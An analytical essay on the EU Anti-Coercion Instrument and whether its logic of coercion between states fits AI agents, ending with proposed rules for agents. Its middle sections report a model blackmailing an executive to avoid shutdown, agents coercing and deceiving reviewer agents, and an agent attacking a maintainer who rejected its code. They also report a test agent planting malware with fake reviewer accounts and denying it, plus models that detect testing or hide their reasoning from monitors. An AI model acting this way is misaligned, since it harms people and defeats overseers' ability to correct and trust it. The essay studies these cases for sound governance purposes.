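The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, came into force on 27 December 2023. Under Article 2, a country outside the Union engages in economic coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the Union or a member state adopt, change, stop or refrain from a particular act. The measure must thereby interfere in their "legitimate sovereign choices". The act can be as minor as stating a position, so the definition covers such a threat when it aims to stop a minister from criticising a foreign election.

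The definition alone would include a great deal of ordinary trade bargaining. To narrow it, the Union must consider these factors:

- how intense, frequent, long-lasting and broad the measure is, and how much pressure it creates;
- whether the foreign country has a pattern of interfering in this way;
- how far the measure encroaches on an area of sovereignty;
- whether the country is acting on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised;
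- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter by negotiation or in court.

These factors combine several of the theories of coercion described earlier. The first is close to the severity test. The fourth considers the purpose of the pressure, which lets the Union distinguish its own sanctions over human rights from the conduct it condemns.

The preamble describes the ban on economic coercion in the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration as binding custom. That claim is stronger than state practice supports, but the operative rules do not depend on it. The Union may respond with countermeasures that break its own obligations only if the foreign measure is illegal. Otherwise, its response must stay within what it is already free to do.

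The procedure divides power between the European Commission, the Union's executive, and the Council of the European Union, where the member governments vote. A qualified majority in the Council is at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the foreign measure | Commission | Normally 4 months |
| Finding that coercion exists | Council, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally no more than 10 |
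| Consulting the foreign country and assessing whether a response is needed | Commission | Up to 6 months for the assessment, unless the case justifies longer |
| Adopting measures | Commission, after a vote by a committee of member states | None |
| Waiting before the measures apply | Foreign country may still give way | Normally up to 3 months |

If every stage took its normal maximum time, about fifteen months would pass between the start of the examination and the first measure. The Commission can move faster, and in urgent cases it may skip the final warning. The committee must also vote on the measures. If there is no qualified majority for or against them, the Commission cannot adopt them at that point and has to amend its draft or appeal to a higher committee.

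The measures can include tariffs, export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, limits on investment and banking, and reduced protection for patents and other intellectual property. They may not exceed the injury to the Union. The Council can also decide to request reparation. If the foreign country has so far only made a threat, the Union can adopt its response in advance, but the response takes effect only on the day the country carries out the threat.

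### China and Lithuania

China's treatment of Lithuania, which began two years before the regulation existed, strongly influenced the instrument. A Taiwanese office opened in Vilnius in November 2021, and China regarded its name as a step towards treating Taiwan as a state. Besides the customs blockage described earlier, China downgraded diplomatic relations with Lithuania. According to the European Commission, Lithuania's exports to China in the first ten months of 2022 were 80% lower than a year earlier. Companies elsewhere in Europe also reported pressure to remove Lithuanian parts from their products.

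These facts fit the definition well. China restricted trade to change a decision about foreign relations that Lithuania was entitled to make, and it had used similar methods against Australia. China would probably rely on the fourth factor and claim it was defending its territorial integrity. That is a recognised concern, but China lost no territory because of the name of an office in Vilnius, and punishing German manufacturers for using Lithuanian parts went well beyond a protest.

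Proof would have been harder, because China published no order and denied imposing a ban. The regulation covers informal action attributable to a state and protects the identity of companies that supply information. Still, a firm that sells far more to China than to Lithuania has little reason to give evidence.

Lithuania's exposure was small, as only about 1% of its exports had gone to China. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *How China’s silent coercion has Europe sanctioning itself* reports the common view that the damage, as in Australia, was sharp but short-lived. It warns that trade figures don't capture the policies governments drop in advance because they fear Chinese retaliation. The instrument cannot easily address this, because if a minister abandons a plan before anyone has threatened anything, the Commission has no foreign measure to examine.

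### The tariffs over Greenland

On 17 January 2026 President Trump announced tariffs on eight countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. TV BUS's *¿Cuál es el instrumento anticoerción, la “bazuca” de la UE* lists them as Denmark, Norway, Sweden, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Finland. Their goods would face an extra tariff of 10% from 1 February and 25% from 1 June, until the parties agreed on a sale of the island.

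Trump's threat over Greenland was a very clear case of coercion under Article 2 of the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument. He stated the demand and the consequence of refusing it, and territory is central to sovereignty. The United States said it needed Greenland for its security, which may be an internationally recognised concern but does not give one state a claim to another's land. American forces also already had a base there under a treaty with Denmark. Norway and the United Kingdom are outside the Union, so the instrument could not have protected them, though it allows the Commission to coordinate with other countries under the same pressure.

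The instrument's timetable was too slow for this threat, because the first tariff was due fifteen days after the announcement and the examination alone may take four months. Antena 3's *Macron vrea “activarea instrumentului anti-coerciție” al UE împotriva SUA* reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France was nevertheless expected to request the instrument's activation. Members of the European Parliament considered blocking a trade agreement with the United States, and the Parliament asked the Commission to use the instrument. The Commission chose to negotiate first. On 21 January Trump withdrew the tariff threat after meeting NATO's secretary general and announcing the outline of an agreement on Greenland.

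No one can say how much the instrument contributed to this. The threat of using it may have strengthened Europe's position, so the lack of retaliation does not show that it is useless. But the Union also had a suspended list of tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, financial markets had fallen, and Trump claimed to have got what he wanted.

Greenland also shows that the remedy depends on the kind of threat. If Denmark had sold the island to avoid the tariffs, Article 52 would not have made the treaty void, because a tariff is not force. But the White House had said in early January that using the military was always an option, and Trump ruled out force only on the day he dropped the tariffs. Denmark could therefore have argued that it had signed under a threat of force, and a court would have had to decide which threat had produced the sale. The Greenlanders' right to self-determination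 would have been a separate obstacle to any sale without their consent.

### Who decides that coercion has occurred

The instrument was still unused on 19 November 2026, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ հանձնաժողովը դիտարկում է կանոնակարգի փոփոխությունը՝ Չինաստանին ավելի արագ հակահարված տալու համար* (2026). Its critics mostly blame the voting procedure. Governments must agree that coercion has taken place before the Union can demand that it stop, and they vote knowing that retaliation may follow.

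In the Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a think-tank paper of 2 November 2026, Lukas Schaupp proposes that the Commission make the finding and governments keep control of the response. He argues that a finding imposes no burden on the foreign country, so it should not need the political support that retaliation needs. He would also require the Commission to open an examination when published indicators, such as a sudden fall in trade, reach a set level.

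The Observatory compiled 27 publicly known episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest directly affected seven states, fewer than half of the 15 whose votes are needed for a finding of coercion, and 12 of the Union's members were not targeted in any episode. The victims therefore always depend on the votes of governments that have suffered no harm and may fear becoming the next target. It is not known whether those governments would refuse to help, because the Council has never voted on a case. Indicators would be better at detecting harm than at identifying its cause, since a recession or a crop disease can also make exports collapse.

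There is a serious case for leaving the decision with governments. The European Union's regulation gives it to the Council because a finding of coercion can significantly affect foreign relations. A finding publicly accuses another government of interfering in Europe's sovereign choices, and that government may retaliate against the accusation itself, even though, as Schaupp notes, a finding imposes no tariff. Horn points out in *Antitvångsinstrumentet* that the effects of using the instrument are hard to predict and would hit some member states harder than others. Those states can reasonably ask for a vote before the dispute begins. If the Commission made a finding and most governments then declined to act on it, the country applying the pressure would also see that the Union was divided.

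On the other hand, whether coercion exists is mainly a question of fact and law, and governments that decide it based on their own exports are not really addressing that question. The European Council on Foreign Relations' 2021 design paper, *Measured response*, recommended the instrument as a "de-politicisation tool". A possible compromise is to let the Commission's finding stand unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within eight weeks. Governments could still stop a reckless accusation, but a hesitant minority could no longer prevent a finding by abstaining.

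In October 2026, France and Germany suggested a similar reversal for the response itself. Under their plan for a new rapid-response instrument, blocking the Commission's measures would require a qualified majority. In mid-November the Commission was considering the plan alongside changes to an older trade regulation, and it planned to present a formal proposal on 9 December. The French and German plan would give the Commission more power at the stage where Schaupp wants governments to have the most, and where the economic risks are greatest.

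Under all of these plans, the alleged victim rather than an outside judge would decide whether coercion has occurred, through either the Commission or the Council. The regulation softens this a little by letting the Commission invite the foreign country to comment before the finding and later agree to international adjudication. If the foreign country also agrees to adjudication and suspends its pressure, the Union must suspend its own measures until the proceedings end.

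## How far AI agents resemble states

The law on threats and coercion suits parties that have no reliable judge above them, depend on one another and expect to meet again. Today's AI agents meet only some of these conditions. People can also copy an agent and rerun its decisions, which they cannot do with a government. The comparison matters because experiments show that some agents coerce others under conditions that encourage it.

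### Experiments on coercion

In 2025 Anthropic gave sixteen models from several developers, including its own Claude Opus 4, access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. When the prompt also asked it to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it decided it was being tested. The scenario left few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the 96% rate is not an estimate of how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use. Developers have since replaced those models.

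*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied coercion between agents, which is closer to the case of two states. In three of its scenarios, one agent needed a second agent, acting as a reviewer, to approve code with a security flaw, a research report that departed from its registered method, or a proposal that raised data-protection problems. In a fourth, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. Six models played the first agent, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 mini played the second.

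The researchers told the first agent to use coercion and gave it tools to do so. Some tools disrupted the reviewer's work, and others exposed a named person to a risk of financial or reputational harm. The reviewer saw the effects as system alerts, so it had reason to believe further threats. Each side could send up to four messages. In other runs, the researchers told the first agent to persuade or to deceive, and in baseline runs they gave it no such instruction. They ran each combination of models and scenario 100 times per instruction.

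| Instruction | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise in approvals, only runs that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 17.7 points |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 35.5 points |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 15.0 points |

These figures are percentage points, pooled over the three review scenarios. Coercion had the smallest effect on both measures. Its two figures differ largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. Even the 15-point figure is probably too high, because an estimate that corrects for how the researchers selected runs gives 6 to 10. Coercion did not help the data-protection proposal, but agents that used it in the other two reviews had approval rates about 30 points higher.

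In the review scenarios, agents made a conditional threat, which leaves the reviewer a choice, in 54% of the coercion transcripts. Milanovic calls this pattern extortion. Agents used a tool to punish the reviewer more often, in 65% of the transcripts. Gemini, Grok and Kimi made threats in nearly every run, while the two Claude models almost never did under the same instructions.

The reviewers mostly resisted. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on their decision. They also approved 943 requests after a threat, but never gave the threat as a reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may have accepted the arguments that came with the threats, or that the arguments may have let them give way without appearing to, as governments often do. The approval rates support the first explanation. Reviewers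 approved 18% of requests from Claude Opus 4.6, which rarely made threats, and the same share from Kimi, but only 12% or 13% from Grok and Gemini, which made threats every time. This is not conclusive, because the models may differ in how well they argue.

Coercion was more effective in the meeting negotiations, where the second agent had no policy to apply. The first agent got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% at baseline. But 44.7% of runs ended without a meeting, often because the second agent offered a compromise and the first kept demanding more. That share might have been lower if the researchers had allowed more than eight messages.

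### Two incidents in 2026

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. The agent then researched his background and published an article attacking his character. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the changes. If he is right, the article was coercive in the same way as a sanction that a state imposes first and offers to lift later. But it might equally have been retaliation, with no further demand.

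The second incident occurred during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge over a total of 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

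In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), it had mistaken two unconnected developers for part of the challenge. The agent disguised the code as an ordinary repair, created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, and emailed the developers to urge them to approve the change. When another user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and substituted a new version. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

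AISI says the agent pressured the maintainer, but it describes the agent using false identities and mentions no threat. The agent's conduct is therefore closer to the false local accounts that Helal counts as coercion. Milanovic's two models would fit it badly, because the maintainer received no ultimatum and kept control over the decision. A rule for agents that covered only threats would miss this conduct, as well as the method that worked best in Smith and colleagues' experiment.

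### What staged tests cannot show

A test can show that a model is able to coerce, but it reveals little about how often the model would do so in actual use. Smith and colleagues instructed their agents to coerce and gave them power over their own reviewer, a setup the researchers do not consider especially realistic when the stakes are high. AISI did not tell its agents to deceive anyone, but some of its runs wrongly gave the agent the impression that no permitted solution existed, which makes an agent more likely to search desperately for any solution. In other runs, agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

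Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, that outside testers gave the model opportunities to undermine AI safety research and it never took one unprompted. But when the testers asked it to tell records of real use from staged ones, it was right 78% of the time. Anthropic advises caution about the first result, because the model might act differently when an opportunity is real, or might misbehave too rarely for a limited test to catch.

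A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual because it expects an examiner, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt. The AISI agent's written reasoning contains traces of both beliefs. It noted that GitHub, the website where it was posting code, was probably "genuinely real", but it apparently still took the developers for characters in the exercise. AISI says it cannot be certain what the agent understood, or when.

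### Whether anyone stands above them

Unlike states, today's agents have a superior, because they run on computers that someone owns and can switch off. AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of the alert. Agents also depend on other people's systems to get things done. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) stresses that agents are software and act largely through APIs, which let one program request a service from another. A bank can design its API to refuse payments above a certain sum, however persistently the agent requests them.

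This control depends on someone noticing what an agent is doing. The unauthorised actions in AISI's test began on 25 July. AISI's security team detected them on 28 July through general monitoring that was not designed to detect such actions.

Like states, AI agents would have no authority above them if they ran where no court or operator could reach them, or if they provided services that nobody dared to interrupt. The second seems more likely. A judge can order a company to switch off the agent that runs a region's electricity, but will hesitate if doing so would also cut off the region's power.

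### Unequal power and dependence

States are very unequal, but even a weak state has some territory, revenue and police of its own. An agent has only what its operator gives it, such as money, computing power and access to other systems, and the operator can double or remove these overnight. Agents can therefore be more unequal than states, and their inequality can change much faster.

A simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents run businesses, shows how one agent might exploit another's dependence. Several agents managed competing vending machines. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work, reports that the agents were told only the most profitable would continue after a year and the rest would face shutdown. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026), an early version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut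 off its supply to dictate prices.

A state that sells its neighbour cheap gas for years and then attaches conditions uses the same method. But the instructions in the simulation practically rewarded ruthlessness, and a real shop can usually find another wholesaler. The comparison would be much closer if agents controlled things that can't be replaced quickly, such as electricity or medical records.

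States often depend on each other, which restrains them, because a government that stops selling gas also loses the income. Two agents might also depend on each other, one for power and the other for data, but this would restrain an agent only if its operator had set it up to take into account what it would lose.

### Repeated dealings and retaliation

A country cannot move away from its neighbours, so a government that breaks its word has to face them again, whereas many AI agents exist for a single task. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that asks an assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents. Together they route the traffic through a defence contractor's network without permission. When the police arrive three months later, some of the agents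 no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one approved the route. The prospect of retaliation cannot deter an agent that will no longer exist when the retaliation comes, though it may deter the company behind it.

Reputation has a similar weakness as a constraint on agents, because it depends on an agent keeping the same identity. When a user publicly challenged its code, the AISI agent considered adopting a new identity and carrying on. A government that has broken a treaty cannot do this, because other states recognise the country whoever speaks for it.

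An agent can hurt someone who refuses it, as Shambaugh found, but it is harder for the victim to retaliate against the agent. If the victim complains to the website or stops doing business, the operator bears the loss and may not know about the dispute. Retaliation sometimes restrains states, but it would restrain agents in the same way only if they had lasting identities and something of their own to lose.

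### A protected sphere of choice

Today's agents have nothing like a state's reserved domain. An agent makes choices within the authority its principal has given it, which the principal can withdraw at any time. If one agent forces another into a bad contract, the second agent's principal loses freedom. Agents would have a reserved domain only if legislators gave them rights against their operators, and legislators can forbid coercion between agents without granting such rights.

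People affected by AI agents have a claim to protection, but it differs from sovereignty. Sovereignty protects the decisions a government makes for a whole population, including those many citizens oppose, whereas rights against threats and fraud protect each person individually. Unlike states, people also live under courts that can fine or imprison them without their consent.

These differences are a reason not to copy the rule of non-intervention unchanged. A country that loses an export market can spread the loss among millions of people, but a patient who loses treatment may have to bear the loss alone. Pressure that international law tolerates between governments may therefore be far too severe when it falls on one person. A government that gives in to economic pressure also usually makes a valid concession for its citizens, but hospitals cannot simply bargain away their patients' rights.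 In the earlier example of the power company that wants patient data, the hospitals' agent might hand over the records to keep the electricity on without having the patients' valid consent.

### Whose act it is

AI agents are not subjects of international law, so they cannot break Article 2(4) or commit unlawful intervention. If a ministry uses an agent to threaten a foreign port, the state is responsible, because it acts through its ministries and the tools they use. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible even when an official body exceeds its instructions, so a government probably could not escape responsibility by arguing that its AI agent went further than anyone intended.

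The conduct of a private company's agent is attributable to a state only if the state instructs, directs or controls it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, but the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses were committed. A government that merely sold computing power to a company would be even harder to hold responsible for the company's agents.

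Such a government might still break another duty, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of foreign states. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court held Albania responsible for the damage to the British ships because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. A government that learned that agents in a data centre on its soil were attacking a neighbour's hospitals, and did nothing, would be in a similar position.

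Within a country, responsibility normally falls on the person or company that uses the agent. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which had to honour a price that its customer service software had wrongly offered. Responsibility was easy to assign in that case because the software was on the airline's own website. The Decoder reported that MJ Rathbun's operator came forward about a week after the article and claimed that he had neither commissioned nor read it. He remained anonymous, so Shambaugh still had no named person to sue.

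Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an agent's act to a human principal. "Thick" identification distinguishes individual agents, each as an actor with stable goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent that did the harm. They think the law needs both, because principals will not be able to supervise everything their agents do.

One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate traceable to the owners. The agents running it would have assets to lose, so they would have reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents that had the same goals.

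This would give agents some of what states have and they lack, namely a lasting identity and something to retaliate against. Its weakness against coercion is that an agent doesn't need a certificate to make a threat. It must identify itself to sign a contract, but it can threaten a supplier anonymously and let the company benefit. Desai and Riedl reject steering agents through incentives and penalties altogether, and would rely on engineering to limit what agents can do. That seems better for today's agents, because an operator can block a harmful action outright, which a penalty cannot do.

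### Copying, speed, commitment and coordination

If one copy of an agent promises to keep supplying a customer and another copy cuts the customer off, it is unclear whether the agent has broken its word. This problem rarely arises with states, because a country has one government that speaks for it. Copying an agent also lets a company apply pressure cheaply in thousands of places at once. Each refusal to deal might be trivial, but together they could shut a small firm out of its market.

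AI agents' speed would leave less time to reconsider. The European Union's procedure against economic coercion can last about fifteen months, while two agents could exchange a demand, a refusal and a penalty within a minute. Today's incidents are not always that fast. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report in which the attack on the software project lasts 34.5 hours. That gave a suspicious user time to test the code and warn others.

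Software could also make commitments more binding. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is "tying hands", which attaches a penalty to breaking the promise, such as punishment by the public. A stronger one is a "foreclosure guarantee", a step that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. An agent's operator might do this by permanently giving up the access needed to shut off a customer's power.

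The same techniques could strengthen threats. A company might start a program that cuts off a customer's supply at midnight unless the customer pays, and make sure that nobody can stop it. Under Roscini's definition, the threatener must be able to choose whether to carry out the threat, so the company could claim that it was now only giving a warning. The answer is to judge the company by its choice to start the program.

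Patell and Guest give two reasons why promises may fail when power changes quickly. A loss that looks large today may be trivial to a party that later becomes dominant, and that party's intentions may also change. Both problems are worse for an agent whose operator can replace its model in an afternoon. After such a replacement, a promise that relies on the agent's good character is worth little, but one backed by money held by a third party could still hold.

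Agents may also cooperate without anyone arranging it. In AISI's test, one agent offered on GitHub to work with others on the same challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. Helal's theory of composite intervention assumes that one state with an overall purpose is behind many acts. Separate agents could produce the same effect without any operator planning it, and a rule that applied only to a single planner would then apply to nobody. Smith and colleagues tested only pairs, so their results don't cover pressure from a group.

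### Inferring intent from reasoning records

Lawyers usually have to infer a state's intent from its conduct, because they cannot read its secret files. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator who can read it may find a plan. In the reasoning that AISI published in summarised form, the agent decided to delay its second account's endorsement "so it reads as independent feedback". This is clearer evidence than most governments leave, and it supports a finding of intent to deceive because it connects the delay to the effect the agent sought, whether or not the agent experienced any intention.

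The record can also reveal what an agent's visible conduct hides. In one test of Mythos Preview, outside testers started the model partway through an attempt to compromise safety research. One version continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. When the model continued, its output was inconsistent with its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Reading only the output would often have misled an observer. The test cases were few and artificial, so the 65% figure is not a general rate of concealment.

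However, a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually influenced it, and a model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that, because of a technical error, the code that scored Mythos Preview in training could read its reasoning in about 8% of one kind of training episode. Anthropic was uncertain how much this had affected the final model's reasoning. AISI uses an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning and actions together to find cheating in tests. It treats the resulting counts as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

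Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable. Smith and colleagues asked their agents whether they had said anything they believed to be false. Among agents that had made false claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted it every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 18% of cases. Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal workings instead. Nelson Mullins reports that Anthropic's specialists found signs that Mythos Preview internally represented one of its workarounds as a policy violation while carrying it out. An outside victim would not normally have the access needed for such analysis.

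Investigators can also rerun an agent from just before it acted, which is impossible with a government. If the agent makes no threat in a rerun where the target has nothing to give, it was probably using the original threat to get something. Anthropic used a related method on its own coding records. It cut them off just before a model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and let models continue from there. The models repeated the destructive behaviour less than half the time. A single threat may therefore reveal little about how an agent usually behaves, although the target has still been threatened.

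All these methods depend on records that the operator usually holds. The operator is also the party most likely to be liable after an incident, so it has a reason to keep the records short or lose them.

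## Rules for AI agents drawn from this law

The law between states suggests six rules for AI agents that bargain with one another or with people:

1. An agent must not threaten to do what it may not do.
2. The ability to cause harm is not a threat, but a message directed at someone can be.
3. An agent must not put pressure on anyone over a listed set of protected choices.
4. Measures that belong to one campaign count together.
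5. An agent may withdraw cooperation unless an earlier commitment forbids it.
6. An agreement obtained by a forbidden threat is void, and someone other than the parties decides whether there was such a threat.

Two of these rules, the list of protected choices and the outside decision-maker, have partial counterparts in published proposals for AI. The other four are inferences from the law between states. Legislators could impose such rules on the companies that operate agents, or the companies could agree on them and train their agents to comply.

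### Threatening what one may not do

In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that a threat to use force is illegal if using that force would be illegal. A similar rule for AI agents would bar them from threatening any act the law forbids, not only violence. For example, an electricity company's agent could not threaten to hack a customer's heating, or to cut off power that the company has promised to supply. Applying the rule would not require a theory of coercion, only a judgment about whether the threatened act would be lawful.

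An agent also needs its principal's permission to act. A company may have the legal right to end a contract but not have authorised its agent to do so. The rule should then forbid the agent from threatening to end the contract, because the customer cannot see the agent's instructions and has good reason to believe the threat.

The rule's main weakness is that it permits threats to do something lawful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Truthful advertisements are usually legal, so the rule would allow this threat even though it is meant to drive out a competitor. Blackmail law goes further because it also considers how the threat relates to the demand, but then someone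 has to judge which combinations are improper. The rule also doesn't cover deception, such as the false identities an agent used in the AI Security Institute's test, so a separate rule against fraud is needed.

### Capability and messages

A company does not threaten a town merely because its agent runs the town's power grid. The International Court of Justice took a similar view of armaments in the Nicaragua case. If control alone counted as a threat, every agent in control of something important would always be breaking the rule against threats.

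The agent would be making a threat if it told a customer that her power might fail unless she accepted its terms. It could send the same message by dimming her lights for a minute just after she refused. Janković's test for implicit threats applies to the dimming, since the test is for a message aimed at an identifiable target, and the operator could tell from its logs whether the timing was a coincidence.

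People can also give in to power when nobody has communicated a threat. A customer who knows that an agent can cut her off may agree to whatever it proposes. Governments may also react to capability alone. Patell and Guest warn that rivals might attack the United States to stop it from acquiring very powerful AI, even if the decisive advantage they fear is technically impossible. The absence of a threat would do little to reassure those rivals.

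International law tolerates large armies partly because nobody can order a state to disarm without its consent. That reason does not apply to AI agents, because a regulator can limit how many households one agent controls or require a manual switch that the agent cannot block. The rule should therefore be used only to decide whether an agent has made a threat, not to argue against limits on what agents can do.

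### Protected choices

The rule on protected choices adapts the ban on intervention. Agents have no reserved domain, so the rule would protect a list of choices made by people and institutions. The list could include how a person votes, whether she accepts medical treatment or shares her medical records, whether she reports an agent's misconduct, and whether an operator shuts an agent down. An agent could still argue for the choice it preferred, but it could not penalize a different choice or threaten to, even with a penalty that would otherwise be lawful.

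Published proposals include similar protections for governments. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how their models should behave. Patell and Guest list writing sovereignty into these specifications among the measures the United States could take without a major technical breakthrough. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) suggest in *Treaty-Following AI* that states could agree to restrain agents from supporting coups or otherwise severely interfering with another government's sovereignty. Extending this protection to individuals is an inference.

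A list of choices is easier to apply than the reserved domain, whose boundary moves whenever a state accepts a new obligation. But the list will omit choices that nobody thought of, and "pressure" is no clearer than "coerce" in the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration. Suppose an electricity company offers a 10% discount to customers who share their medical records. Whether this rewards customers who share or penalizes those who refuse depends on which price counts as normal, and the company can choose which one to advertise that way.

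A stricter version would forbid an agent from making a service or its price depend on a protected choice at all. This would avoid the argument about the baseline, but it would rule out some reasonable deals. A life insurer, for example, needs medical information to set a premium. The rule would need an exception for information that the service requires, and companies would try to widen that exception.

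### Campaigns

Within a week, an agent could delay a customer's repairs, raise her deposit, refuse her a payment plan and move her to a slower helpline. Each step might be lawful and fairly minor. Under a rule modelled on Helal's theory of composite intervention, a judge would ask whether the steps served one demand and would assess their combined harm. Without such a rule, an agent could easily split a forbidden measure into dozens of permitted ones.

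It can be hard to decide whose measures to add up. Arbel and colleagues tell a story about a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself, and they ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. A judge applying this rule wouldn't need to answer that question, because the judge could add up everything that agents did for the same principal.

That solution is not available when the agents work for different companies. Competition law in many countries forbids some agreements between rivals to refuse a customer, but agents might produce the same result without an agreement, by watching one another. A reasonable extension would cover an agent that knows others are refusing a customer to extract a concession and joins them to increase the pressure. It would not cover five agents that separately conclude that the customer does not pay her bills. Telling these cases apart would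 require records from all five companies.

The rule also shares the law's problem of deciding how much of a campaign must be unlawful before the whole campaign is prohibited. Helal would allow a campaign made up entirely of lawful measures. For agents, it may be better to judge even such a campaign by its combined harm, but companies would then find it harder to know in advance what is allowed.

### Withdrawing cooperation

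The Nicaragua judgment left states free to stop trading unless they had promised to continue. A rule modeled on it would let an AI agent stop dealing with another party unless its principal had promised to continue. Agents could still leave a negotiation, and the rule would be easy to apply because a judge can compare what an agent did with what its principal had promised.

The rule works badly when the stronger side writes the promises. An electricity company could renew its customers' contracts one day at a time, so that it never owed anyone more than a day's power. In Andon Labs' simulation, an agent threatened to cut off a competitor it had made dependent on its supplies. The rule would forbid this only if the agent had promised to keep supplying the competitor.

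One remedy is a minimum notice period. The 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua required a year's notice to end it, and many countries limit how quickly a utility may disconnect a household. Legislators could require agents that provide essential services to give customers enough time to find a replacement, whatever the contract says. The company could still end the contract. Notice matters more with agents than with states because an agent can end a thousand contracts in a second, while customers may need weeks to replace the service.

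### Void agreements and an outside decision

Under the law of treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. The same rule for AI agents would stop a company from enforcing an agreement its agent had extorted. Courts already set aside contracts signed under duress, so the rule would add the most where agents act for different governments or where no court clearly has authority.

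The International Law Commission made coerced treaties void from the start, partly because a frightened government might otherwise choose to keep one. That reason is weaker for a resident who gave up her medical records to renew her electricity contract. She probably wants to cancel the term about her records and keep the electricity. For private contracts, a judge should be able to strike out only the terms obtained by threat.

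Maas and Olasunkanmi similarly suggest that a treaty meant to guide AI agents could set up a special tribunal with authority to interpret it. Having an outside body decide would avoid the weakness of the European Union's procedure against economic coercion, in which the alleged victim decides whether coercion has occurred.

Proving that a threat caused an agreement could be easier with AI agents than it is between states. Iceland could not show what its government would have done in 1961 without the Royal Navy nearby. If an AI agent signed a contract under threat, an investigator could rerun the agent without the threat and see whether it still signed.

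Voiding an agreement helps much less when the parties cannot undo the concession. A court can order a company to delete medical records but cannot easily check that no copy remains. Other agents may also have made hundreds of contracts that rely on the original agreement before anybody complains. In these cases, an order that stops the transfer at once is more useful than a judgment a year later.

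### One threat in four versions

In this example with invented numbers, an electricity company's agent demands a resident's medical records. She would lose 30 by handing them over, in whatever unit she measures her losses. The agent threatens a loss of 70 if she refuses, and she believes it will carry out the threat with probability q. Her expected loss from refusing is therefore 70q, so she gives in when 70q is greater than 30, or when q is above 3/7 (about 43%).

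The agent could threaten to:

- sabotage her heating by hacking it;
- breach her contract by cutting off the power before it expires;
- refuse to renew the contract when it expires;
- refuse to supply her together with the agents of the other four companies in town.

Assume that each would cost her 70. The pressure on her is then the same in every version, but the rules treat them differently.

| Rule | Sabotage | Breach of contract | Non-renewal | Joint refusal by five agents |
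|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful threats | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, unless competition law forbids it |
| Directed message | Counts as a threat | Counts as a threat | Counts as a threat | Counts as a threat |
| Protected choices | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Campaigns | No effect | No effect | No effect | Counts as one act with a loss of 70 |
| Withdrawing cooperation | Gives no permission | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, if no company has promised to supply her |
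| Void agreements | Void | Void | Void, because the records are protected | Void, because the records are protected |

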